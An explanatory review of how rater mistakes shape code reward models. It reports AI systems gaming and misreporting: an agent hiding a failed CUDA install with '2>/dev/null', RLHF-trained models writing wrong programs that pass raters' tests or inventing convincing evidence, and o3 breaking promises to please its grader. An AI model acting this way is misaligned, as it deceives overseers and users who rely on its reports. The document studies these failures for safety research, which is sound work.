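Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for commenting, at 1.93. The commenting gap is almost the same as the average of 1.94 expected if two people picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random. The researchers tried to screen out careless annotators, but the averages don't show how much of the disagreement came from firm but opposing tastes and how much from inconsistent answers.

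One of the commenting pairs contained a function for generating Fibonacci numbers. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. Either preference is reasonable as a matter of taste. But the function crashes when the input is zero, because its check for invalid input only catches negative numbers. The added comments describe this check as handling incorrect input. The experts were not looking for bugs, but a rater judging correctness could easily take that comment as evidence that the check works.

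Some of the other disagreements involved more than taste. In one complexity pair, the first program took exponentially longer as its input grew, while the second used a much faster method. One of the three experts still slightly preferred the slow program, citing the comments. That expert knew which program was slower and made a deliberate trade-off, but the choice would look the same in a preference pair as a failure to notice the difference.

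Opposing tastes can partly cancel out when a developer combines the choices of many raters. If half of them like extensive comments and half don't, neither style gains much overall. But raters in both groups may be more inclined to trust a commented program, and combining their choices would not cancel out that shared tendency.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied judgements people had made in the course of ordinary work. For software, these included which proposed changes maintainers accepted and which Stack Overflow answers people accepted or voted for. The researchers tried to predict these choices with automatic checks, then added criteria that a language model could apply from a written description, and finally trained a model directly on the choices.

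For proposed code changes, the most informative automatic checks included whether the change fixed failing tests without breaking others, and the most informative written criteria included whether its message explained what had changed and why. Together, the checks and criteria missed 8% to 28% of what the fully trained model could predict about software preferences, depending on the task. So some of what people agree on when judging code is hard to put into instructions.

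The data contain no independent labels of correctness, so this remainder could reflect sound judgement, a shared bias toward polished work, or both. The importance of the message is also ambiguous. A clear message helps others review the change, so maintainers have good reason to want one, but an author can write an equally clear message for a change that doesn't work.

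## How raters' errors enter the reward model

Raters make both random and systematic mistakes. A random mistake might be a misclick or a guess between two programs that look equally good. A systematic mistake recurs because the same kind of wrong answer tends to look better than the correct one. Random mistakes mostly weaken the preferences the reward model learns, but systematic mistakes can teach it to score wrong answers above correct ones.

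### A model of the labels

The formula from the previous section shows the difference. The broken program wins with probability $(1-d)s$, where $d$ is the chance that a rater notices the flaw and $s$ is the chance that a rater who misses it picks the broken program (there written $c$ and $w$). If a reward model trains on many pairs of this kind, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that it will settle on the score gap that reproduces the raters' choices:

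$$r(\text{working}) - r(\text{broken}) = \ln\frac{1-(1-d)s}{(1-d)s}.$$

The numbers below are made up for illustration. They cover an easy bug, which raters notice 60% of the time, and a subtle one, which they notice 20% of the time. Raters who miss the flaw guess at random when $s = 0.5$, and lean towards the broken program because of its better presentation when $s = 0.7$.

| | Easy bug ($d = 0.6$) | Subtle bug ($d = 0.2$) |
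|---|---|---|
| Broken program wins, $s = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score gap, $s = 0.5$ | +1.39 | +0.41 |
| Broken program wins, $s = 0.7$ | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Score gap, $s = 0.7$ | +0.94 | −0.24 |

When raters who miss a bug guess at random, the reward model still scores the correct program higher as long as raters sometimes notice the bug, but the margin shrinks as the bug gets harder to see. When presentation sways raters toward the broken program and the bug is subtle, the reward model learns to score the broken program higher. Those scores are the best fit to the raters' labels, so they don't indicate a fault in the training.

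The gap changes sign when the broken program wins exactly half the time, which happens at $d = 1 - 1/(2s)$, or about 0.29 for $s = 0.7$. If raters notice a flaw more than half the time, the gap stays positive no matter how attractive the broken program is.

Collecting more pairs helps with random mistakes because they average out, making the correct order clearer. With the subtle bug and $s = 0.7$, more pairs make the wrong order more likely to prevail. The probability that most labels favour the broken program is about 87% with 100 such pairs and almost 100% with 1,000.

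The calculation treats each kind of bug separately, but a real reward model learns from all its pairs at once. Suppose half of the pairs contain the easy bug and half the subtle one, again with $s = 0.7$. The broken program then wins 42% of all comparisons. A reward model that responded to both bugs in the same way would learn a gap of +0.32 and rank both kinds of pair correctly. A model that could tell the bugs apart could fit the labels better, but it would then prefer the broken program in pairs with the subtle bug. A more capable reward model may therefore reproduce the raters' systematic errors more closely.

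### What majority voting can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy is to ask several raters and record the majority's choice. If each of three independent raters picks the broken program with probability $p$, it wins the vote with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. Voting makes the more common choice win more often, whether or not that choice is right:

| Broken program wins, $s = 0.7$ | One rater | Three raters | Nine raters |
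|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Subtle bug | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Even the improvement for the easy bug depends on the raters noticing it independently. If they share a blind spot, all three notice the flaw or all three miss it. They miss it 40% of the time, and the broken program then wins the vote 78% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 31%, slightly higher than with a single rater. Real raters probably fall between these two cases. In the CodePrefBench study, all three developers overlooked the same word in one task.

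A developer might also keep only the pairs on which all three raters agree. If the raters are independent, this leaves about 6% of the labels wrong for the easy bug. For the subtle bug, it raises the share of wrong labels from 56% to 67%.

Agreement between raters does not measure their accuracy. Two independent raters who are each wrong with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is the same for an error rate of $1-p$. If every pair had one right answer and all raters were equally error-prone, the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors would fit an error rate of either 16% or 84%. An error rate of 84% is hard to believe over a whole dataset but quite possible for one kind of subtle bug. To tell which rate applies, the developer needs oracle labels for at least a sample of the pairs.

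### Raters who see only part of what happened

In these examples, the flaw is in the material the rater sees, though the rater may miss it. When a model acts as an agent, running commands and editing files, the rater may never see evidence of a flaw. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards in that case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

They distinguish what actually happened from what the rater observes, such as a log. The rater cares about the actual events but has to infer them from the log. Write $G(h)$ for the true value of a history of events $h$, $O(h)$ for the log it produces, and $B(h' \mid o)$ for the probability that a rater who sees log $o$ assigns to history $h'$. The rater judges each history by its expected value given the log:

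$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\, G(h').$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater's choices reflect $G$, but it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$. The policy then maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over its own behaviour, instead of $J$, the average of $G$.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics cards. The rater sees only a log of the output. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA installation command to discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

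Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$ points, because the user would want to know. Suppose that $r$ is 5 and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure:

| What happens after the drivers are installed | True value | Value judged from the log |
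|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −1 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −9 | −1 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but to the rater it looks three points better than an honest failure, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the rater would prefer it 95% of the time. Hiding errors is advantageous as long as the rater's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 50% here. A program that catches every exception and returns a default value can similarly mislead a rater who looks only at its output.

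Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a trained policy, compared with a reference policy, makes raters overestimate its results more on average and scores higher on $J_{\text{obs}}$. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

The second failure they define is overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. In another example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation produces no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the user dislikes the clutter. RLHF favours the detailed log if the rater is too suspicious of silence, and favours skipping NumPy if the rater is trusting enough to assume it is there. With a 90% chance of success and a one-point penalty for clutter, RLHF switches between these two behaviours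 at the point where the rater believes silence means success 70% of the time. On either side of that point, it misses the best behaviour, which is to install NumPy without detailed logging.

The general theorem compares a truly optimal policy, which maximizes $J$, with one that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, when neither policy maximizes both. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, because $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the first policy to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference grows, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The problem also affects direct preference optimization.

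### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same log, that training data are unlimited, and that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. It also assumes one rater with fixed values, who weighs every possible history and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't reason this way, but expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

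The result doesn't show how often either failure occurs in practice or how much harm it does. If the policy that looks best to the rater is also optimal, the theorem doesn't apply. The experiments confirmed most of the predicted switching points, but they used simulated raters and small artificial environments instead of real people and language models.

The theorem also concerns missing information, so it doesn't formally cover a rater who has the whole program on screen but lacks the time or knowledge to understand it. The comparison is still reasonable, because a rater can't judge lines they never read any better than lines that are hidden.

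A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing any logs. Raters misjudge the policy on average when their beliefs about it don't match its behavior. Training can cause this by making the policy hide more errors while the rater's suspicion stays the same.

In principle, a developer could correct for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. Given the rater's exact beliefs, the learning procedure found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Developers don't know their raters' exact beliefs, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so a developer cannot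 infer from the rater's choices how much each outcome is worth separately.

### Subtle errors against style

Reward models show the pattern that the label model predicts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 of them in *RM-Bench* on pairs in which one answer was right and the other contained an error, including 228 coding pairs and 529 mathematics pairs. For each of these coding and mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated several answers, and the researchers picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Because both answers came from the same model, a reward model could not get the pair right just by giving a stronger model's output a higher score.

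GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that there were three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The researchers call a comparison easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

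The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation. Guessing would give 50%. These averages also include general chat and safety questions. In the hard comparisons, the model chose the right answer 30.7% of the time for code and 28.4% for mathematics.

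These figures probably exaggerate how often style decides between two programs in practice. The researchers note that language models tend to present code in a consistent style, so the normal comparisons are closer to ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o may also have damaged some correct answers when it shortened them, which would make the hard scores misleadingly low. But style cannot explain why the model averaged only 54.5% on code across all nine comparisons, barely better than guessing.

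Scoring correctness separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model from Nvidia, gives each answer separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety questions, but that the scores of good and bad answers overlapped heavily for code and mathematics.

### Where the preference for style comes from

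A test like this measures the reward model, not the raters, so it can't establish alone that the fault came from human labels. The training data provides more direct evidence. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work showing that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets. This is not an error rate, because longer answers may often be better. But that earlier work also found that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

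Wang and colleagues then changed how much weight each training pair received, without collecting new pairs or changing any labels. They started from a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each training pair, they estimated how a larger weight would affect the model's errors on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used these estimates to choose weights that should improve the hard results at the expense of the easy ones, and trained the model again:

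| Accuracy over all subjects | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Since only the weights changed, the experiment shows that the mix of training pairs strongly affects how much a reward model relies on style. But the gain on hard comparisons is almost the same size as the loss on easy ones, and accuracy with matching styles fell slightly. The new weights made the model less sensitive to style without making it better at finding errors. In terms of the label model, the change moved $s$ towards 0.5 and left $d$ nearly unchanged. The researchers also chose the weights using the same benchmark, so the improvement might be smaller on other pairs.

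### Newer tests of code and mathematics

Reward models have improved since 2024, and some older tests are no longer very informative. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench, the most widely used test, as close to saturated. It also reports that GPT-4o and leading reward models score only about 64% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose questions have objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to RewardBench with new prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

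For code, Paul and colleagues give the most detailed recent results. Besides ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect programs, they used an adversarial collection, in which someone had altered such pairs with tricks known to fool automated judges:

| Reward model | Ordinary correctness pairs | Adversarial pairs in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 55.9% |
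| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 57.7% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 75.4% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 83.0% |

The first four models perform almost equally on ordinary pairs, but three of them do only slightly better than guessing on the adversarial ones. CodeScaler and Themis, which specialise in code, do much better on the adversarial pairs. Themis learned partly from bug fixes and deliberately added errors, where the faulty version is known without a rater having to find the fault. Better labels may therefore explain part of its lead. But the models also differ in size, design and the rest of their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

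Most of the existing reward models also struggled with programs that pass nearly all their tests, which are similar to the subtle-bug case in the label model, though that result is based on only 37 pairs. These models did worse on bug fixes from real projects than on programming-contest problems.

Some benchmarks can't detect errors that reward models inherit from raters, because they use human choices as the right answers. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tests reward models on about 4,700 human votes between coding answers, with and without giving the models the programs' output. Most models matched the votes better with the output, although a few got worse. But if a voter chose the wrong answer because they missed a bug, a reward model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

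Even a reward model benchmark with reliable labels only partly predicts how well a trained policy will perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores on their test and the performance of policies trained with them, but they compared only four reward models, so the correlation could plausibly be due to chance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with RLHF results among top reward models. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation for their newer test, but according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still poorly understand the relationship. One likely reason benchmarks are imperfect predictors is that their answers are fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards those the reward model overrates.

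## What happens when a model is trained against fallible checks

As training moves a model towards the answers that score best, human raters may also find its mistakes harder to spot. To measure this effect, Wen and colleagues trained a small code model against a deliberately simple check, then asked people to judge programs the model wrote before and after training. Their study is the most direct evidence on the question, although other researchers have since found serious problems with part of it.

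### Why a weak check favours hidden errors

Suppose that a program earns 1 point if it passes two simple tests and 0 points otherwise. A correct program and a wrong program that passes both tests then earn the same reward. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model writes program $y$, $R(y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In theory, the best policy under this penalty is

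$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the weight of every passing program by the same factor, whether or not the program is correct. The table uses a factor of ten and made-up starting shares for an easy problem and a hard one:

| | Correct | Wrong, passes both tests | Wrong, fails a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
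| Easy problem, after training | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Hard problem, before training | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Hard problem, after training | 7% | 64% | 29% |

Training mostly adds correct programs on the easy problem, but on the hard problem it mostly adds wrong programs that pass, because the starting model almost never writes a correct one. Among wrong programs, the share that pass both tests rises from 18% to 69%, so a rater who writes similar tests will catch far fewer of them. In the calculation, this doesn't require the policy to know about raters or intend to deceive them.

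### The programming experiment

Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model with seven billion parameters, and trained it to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

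The researchers chose this check to imitate the few simple tests that raters write. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

For the main study, the researchers hired 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each person judged ten practice programs, and the researchers dropped anyone who cheated or tested carelessly, leaving ten raters. Raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The interface blocked copying to stop raters from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Raters didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

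Raters earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence, $2 for saying they were unsure, and $1 or $2 for a wrong verdict. A rater who guessed at random and claimed full confidence would average $5, more than the $2 for admitting doubt, so the researchers advise caution in interpreting the confidence ratings. But raters had a clear financial reason to get the verdict right.

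After reinforcement learning, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Their false positive rate, calculated only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Nearly all the additional mistakes raters made were accepting wrong programs. If the share of correct programs had stayed exactly the same, approval would have risen by the increase in wrongly accepted programs minus any increase in wrongly rejected ones, and the error rate would have risen by the sum of the two. Since approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, wrongful rejections can hardly have changed.

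Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Both averages are close to the ten-minute limit, so the study doesn't show whether a longer check would have caught the additional faults.

Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The false positive rates come from only about 100 problems, so sampling error alone could move the 18-point rise by roughly 13 points in either direction. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

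### How the wrong programs passed

Each rater wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, but its reward came from very similar ones. In one example, a program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. If four tests were drawn at random from the full set, this program would pass all four in only about one of every 200 draws.

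The wrong programs also became harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions, which split a program into separately named parts, and had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. In another example, the starting model wrote a clearly structured program that passed 58.1% of the full tests. The rater who checked it saw from the code that it missed a condition and rejected it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed 32.6%. The rater for this one struggled to follow the code, wrote three tests instead, and accepted the program when all three passed.

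Obscure code fooled raters in this experiment, although earlier studies suggested that raters favour tidy, well-explained code. The reward was based only on running the programs, so readable code earned nothing extra. Training with a reward model based on people's choices might have made the code tidier while leaving its faults in place.

Raters also checked programs in ways that happened to miss the trained model's errors. They often looked first for code that could fail at the edges of its input, for example by reading beyond the end of a list. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk, starting with no money, could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked at the banknotes of the previous two people in the queue without checking that there were two, and raters easily spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it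 made that check and passed five of a rater's tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly in earlier research on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a particular trigger appeared. On their own trained model, the method did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that training had made a certain kind of wrong program more common without giving the model a hidden rule about when to write bad code.

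As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for passing all the tests and collected human verdicts on 160 of the 250 problems from the main study. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. These results point to the weak check as the reason the original training misled raters so much more.

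### The question-answering experiment

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment using questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages averaging roughly 5,000 tokens. The model, based on Meta's Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The 35 raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

The researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences recorded on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

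| | General preferences | Question-answering evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% |

Wen and colleagues report that the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward model. With the other reward model, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often in its arguments.

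The version with general preferences is the closest of the three set-ups to ordinary RLHF, because its reward model learned from pairs of answers that people had compared. Later researchers also found the clearest problems in this version.

### Problems with the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the original study. They had planned to build on that work but became suspicious when the models they trained almost always chose the same letter. In some runs about 98% of the answers were A, and in others about 98% were B. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

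They found that the reward model was never given the passage that the question was about, so it couldn't check an answer against the text and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. The training code also cut the stories given to the policy to less than a tenth of the average story length, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The policy could therefore seldom improve its reward by answering correctly, but it could still learn to argue more convincingly.

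Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer text. They also asked the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

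The cause became less clear when the researchers kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions must have helped remove the original pattern. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, which is more than this test supports. They did not separate the effects of the new model and the new instructions, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors.

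The repair nevertheless seriously weakens the question-answering result. Wen and colleagues had presented the training as a "standard RLHF pipeline", and a competent developer would normally give both the policy and the reward model access to the text in question. Once both had access, the same kind of training made the model much more accurate.

### What the critique means for the programming result

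The critique is less damaging for programming, where the reward came from running the program and so contained real information about correctness. Wen and colleagues also described the reward's main weakness in their paper, which is that it relied on only two simple tests.

Chandna and colleagues found that the training code for the programming task cut each problem description at 384 tokens, a limit that had not been disclosed. This removed part of the description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. A model that isn't given all the requirements can still write a program that passes simple tests, but it will have trouble writing a correct one. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Longer programs were likely to be cut off and fail, so the limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues observed.

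The critics did not repeat the reinforcement learning for programming or the human study for either task. For programming, they checked the lengths of the problems and solutions and tested the published starting model, which solved 35% of the problems, similar to the original figure. In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the programming effect.

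The control run with the full tests may help settle this. If Wen and colleagues used the same length limits there, the limits alone can't explain why raters accepted so many more wrong programs after training on two tests. But the paper doesn't mention the limits, so this is an assumption.

In a reply included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues point out that popular reinforcement-learning software often cuts long inputs short, and that leading laboratories may have the computing power to avoid this but many other companies may not. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

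The reply's defence of the set-up's realism is stronger for programming than for question answering. A developer with limited computing power might shorten some problem descriptions. But a rater with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation or a name, as the raters in this study could, while a judge without the passage can't check anything. Wen and colleagues now describe the work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. In the original paper, they had contrasted their approach with studies that build in such flaws.

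As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the programming experiment. A commenter on the forum version reports asking Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to look for bugs in the original code. It found the shortened inputs and a few possible errors in the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the commenter had not checked them.

Some of the programming evidence does not depend on the disputed training. The raters were selected, had ten minutes, could run the code and earned a bonus for being right. Before any reinforcement learning, they still gave the wrong verdict on 31.3% of programs and, in the false positive comparison, accepted 29.6% of the incorrect ones.

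The comparison before and after training shows that optimizing for a few simple tests can produce incorrect programs that pass similar tests written by people. It doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial RLHF. The programming reward was not learned from human preferences, and it ignored explanations and style. A developer who uses a large, varied test suite is closer to the control run, in which raters were misled far less, but the same risk would remain for any requirement the suite doesn't test.

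### Code that hides its own failures

Many programmers complain that language models write over-defensive code, which guards against every conceivable error, often by hiding it. A common form is the catch-all exception handler. An exception is a signal that something has gone wrong, and it stops the program unless the program handles it. A catch-all handler intercepts every exception and lets the program continue.

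The forum post *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* gives the example of a function that fetches a number from a database and, if anything goes wrong, logs a warning and returns zero. A real zero and a failed connection then look the same to the rest of the program. The temperature program could likewise return zero whenever a reading contains text instead of a number. A rater who tried a list with such a reading would see a believable temperature instead of an error message.

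Raters could encourage models to write catch-all handlers, because a crash is one of the few faults that raters notice without effort, and a handler replaces it with a fault that takes careful checking to find. The CUDA example in the previous section showed in theory how hiding an error message can be rewarded. But this explanation is a conjecture, since no published study appears to have measured whether raters prefer programs with catch-all handlers, or whether such preferences make models write more of them.

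The programmers who complain about the habit mostly blame something other than human preference. The forum post attributes it to reinforcement learning that penalises crashes and failed tests. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher, wrote that models seem "mortally terrified of exceptions" and also suspected the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Neither offers measurements to support the explanation. If they are right, automatic checks could produce this kind of code without any human preference for it.

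The cinema example doesn't show that raters reward unnecessary handlers, although the trained model also guarded against an edge case that raters tended to look for. The model's reward came from two tests, and checking that a list item exists is often good practice.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* describes a method that could help answer the question. A language model marks which answer in each pair does better on each of several criteria, including robustness and error handling. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each criterion predicts developers' choices. In the one code edit the paper illustrates, the developer chose the less robust answer with more comments, while the automated judge chose the more robust one. This is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts, but it is a single example. The robustness criterion covers both useful handling of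 edge cases and handlers that hide failures, so a preference for one could mask a dislike of the other.

Models can adopt a defensive style when they expect it to be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In some documents, for example, the grader preferred one coding style and users another. The researchers then gave the copies ordinary programming tasks to see whose supposed preference they followed.

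They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. This result is an average over 14 coding evaluations and three style features, including defensive coding, so it doesn't show how much defensive coding changed on its own. The preferences were also invented, so the result doesn't show what real graders or raters reward.

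The same method produced a larger effect in a test of honesty, where the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents claiming that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents claiming that it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Repeated selection was enough to explain why more wrong programs passed in the programming experiment, but these results suggest that further training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes the check rewards.

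Researchers also use the term over-defence for unnecessary actions by coding agents, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models took such actions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, even when the task ruled them out. Runs with these extra actions succeeded as often as the others, so a reward based only on success could not discourage them. The researchers instead trained the agent on preference pairs at the points where the unnecessary behaviour began. This reduced the behaviour and cut median running time from 143 to 90 seconds. Catch-all handlers are a different problem, but a reward based only on passing tests would also fail to discourage a handler that leaves the test results unchanged.

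## AI-written critiques that help raters find bugs

Raters can often recognise a fault that they would not have found on their own. Suppose a note beside Program A reads "returns 0 when every reading is below zero". A rater who had only thought of trying 12, 19 and 15 degrees can now try −5 and −3 and confirm this within seconds. A written comment like this, which names a specific problem in an answer, is called a critique. Researchers have trained language models, known as critic models, to write critiques for raters.

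The approach relies on the assumption that checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. This is more plausible than the assumption that judging code is easier than writing it, because a good critique gives the rater a line to read or an input to try. In the label model from the earlier section, a critique is meant to raise $d$, the chance that the rater notices the flaw.

### A first test on summaries

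In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested AI-written critiques on summaries that answer a question about a text. One critique identified an error in a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game. The team trained one model to write summaries, criticise them and predict whether a person would find a critique helpful. They trained it on all three tasks by having it imitate examples from contractors, without reinforcement learning.

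For the main experiment, the researchers collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other contractors then listed every problem they could find, with no time limit. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

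Raters who saw AI-written critiques reported about 50% more problems. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and gave the summaries an average of 4.9 points out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the extra problems were minor, and most concerned missing information, but raters also reported a greater number of serious problems and inaccuracies. In an earlier trial, raters spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw no critiques or eight, but they reported 0.74 problems without critiques and 1.31 with them.

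Because the writers of misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them, these summaries allowed a stricter test of whether critiques help raters find real problems. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers also judged whether the other reported problems were valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without critiques and 71% with them. But because raters reported more problems with critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

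The difference between 27% and 45% could have a large effect on training. Suppose the same detection rates applied to pairs of programs, and raters who missed the flaw picked the broken program 70% of the time. The broken program would win 51% of comparisons without critiques and 39% with them, so adding critiques would shift the reward model from slightly favoring broken programs to favoring working ones. This is only an illustration, since the experiment involved summaries, and it assumes that critiques never lead raters to reject a working program.

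### Why the first test was inconclusive

The first critic model did not clearly help raters compare answers, which is the task that produces preference data. Saunders and colleagues began by giving raters critiques while they chose between answers, and treated the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that were within the noise. The team then switched to having raters list problems.

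This scoring method may have hidden some of the critiques' benefit. If all five unassisted raters missed a flaw and a rater with a critique found it, the researchers would have counted the assisted rater as wrong. The method is also a weak measure of the errors that raters share, which do the most harm in preference data.

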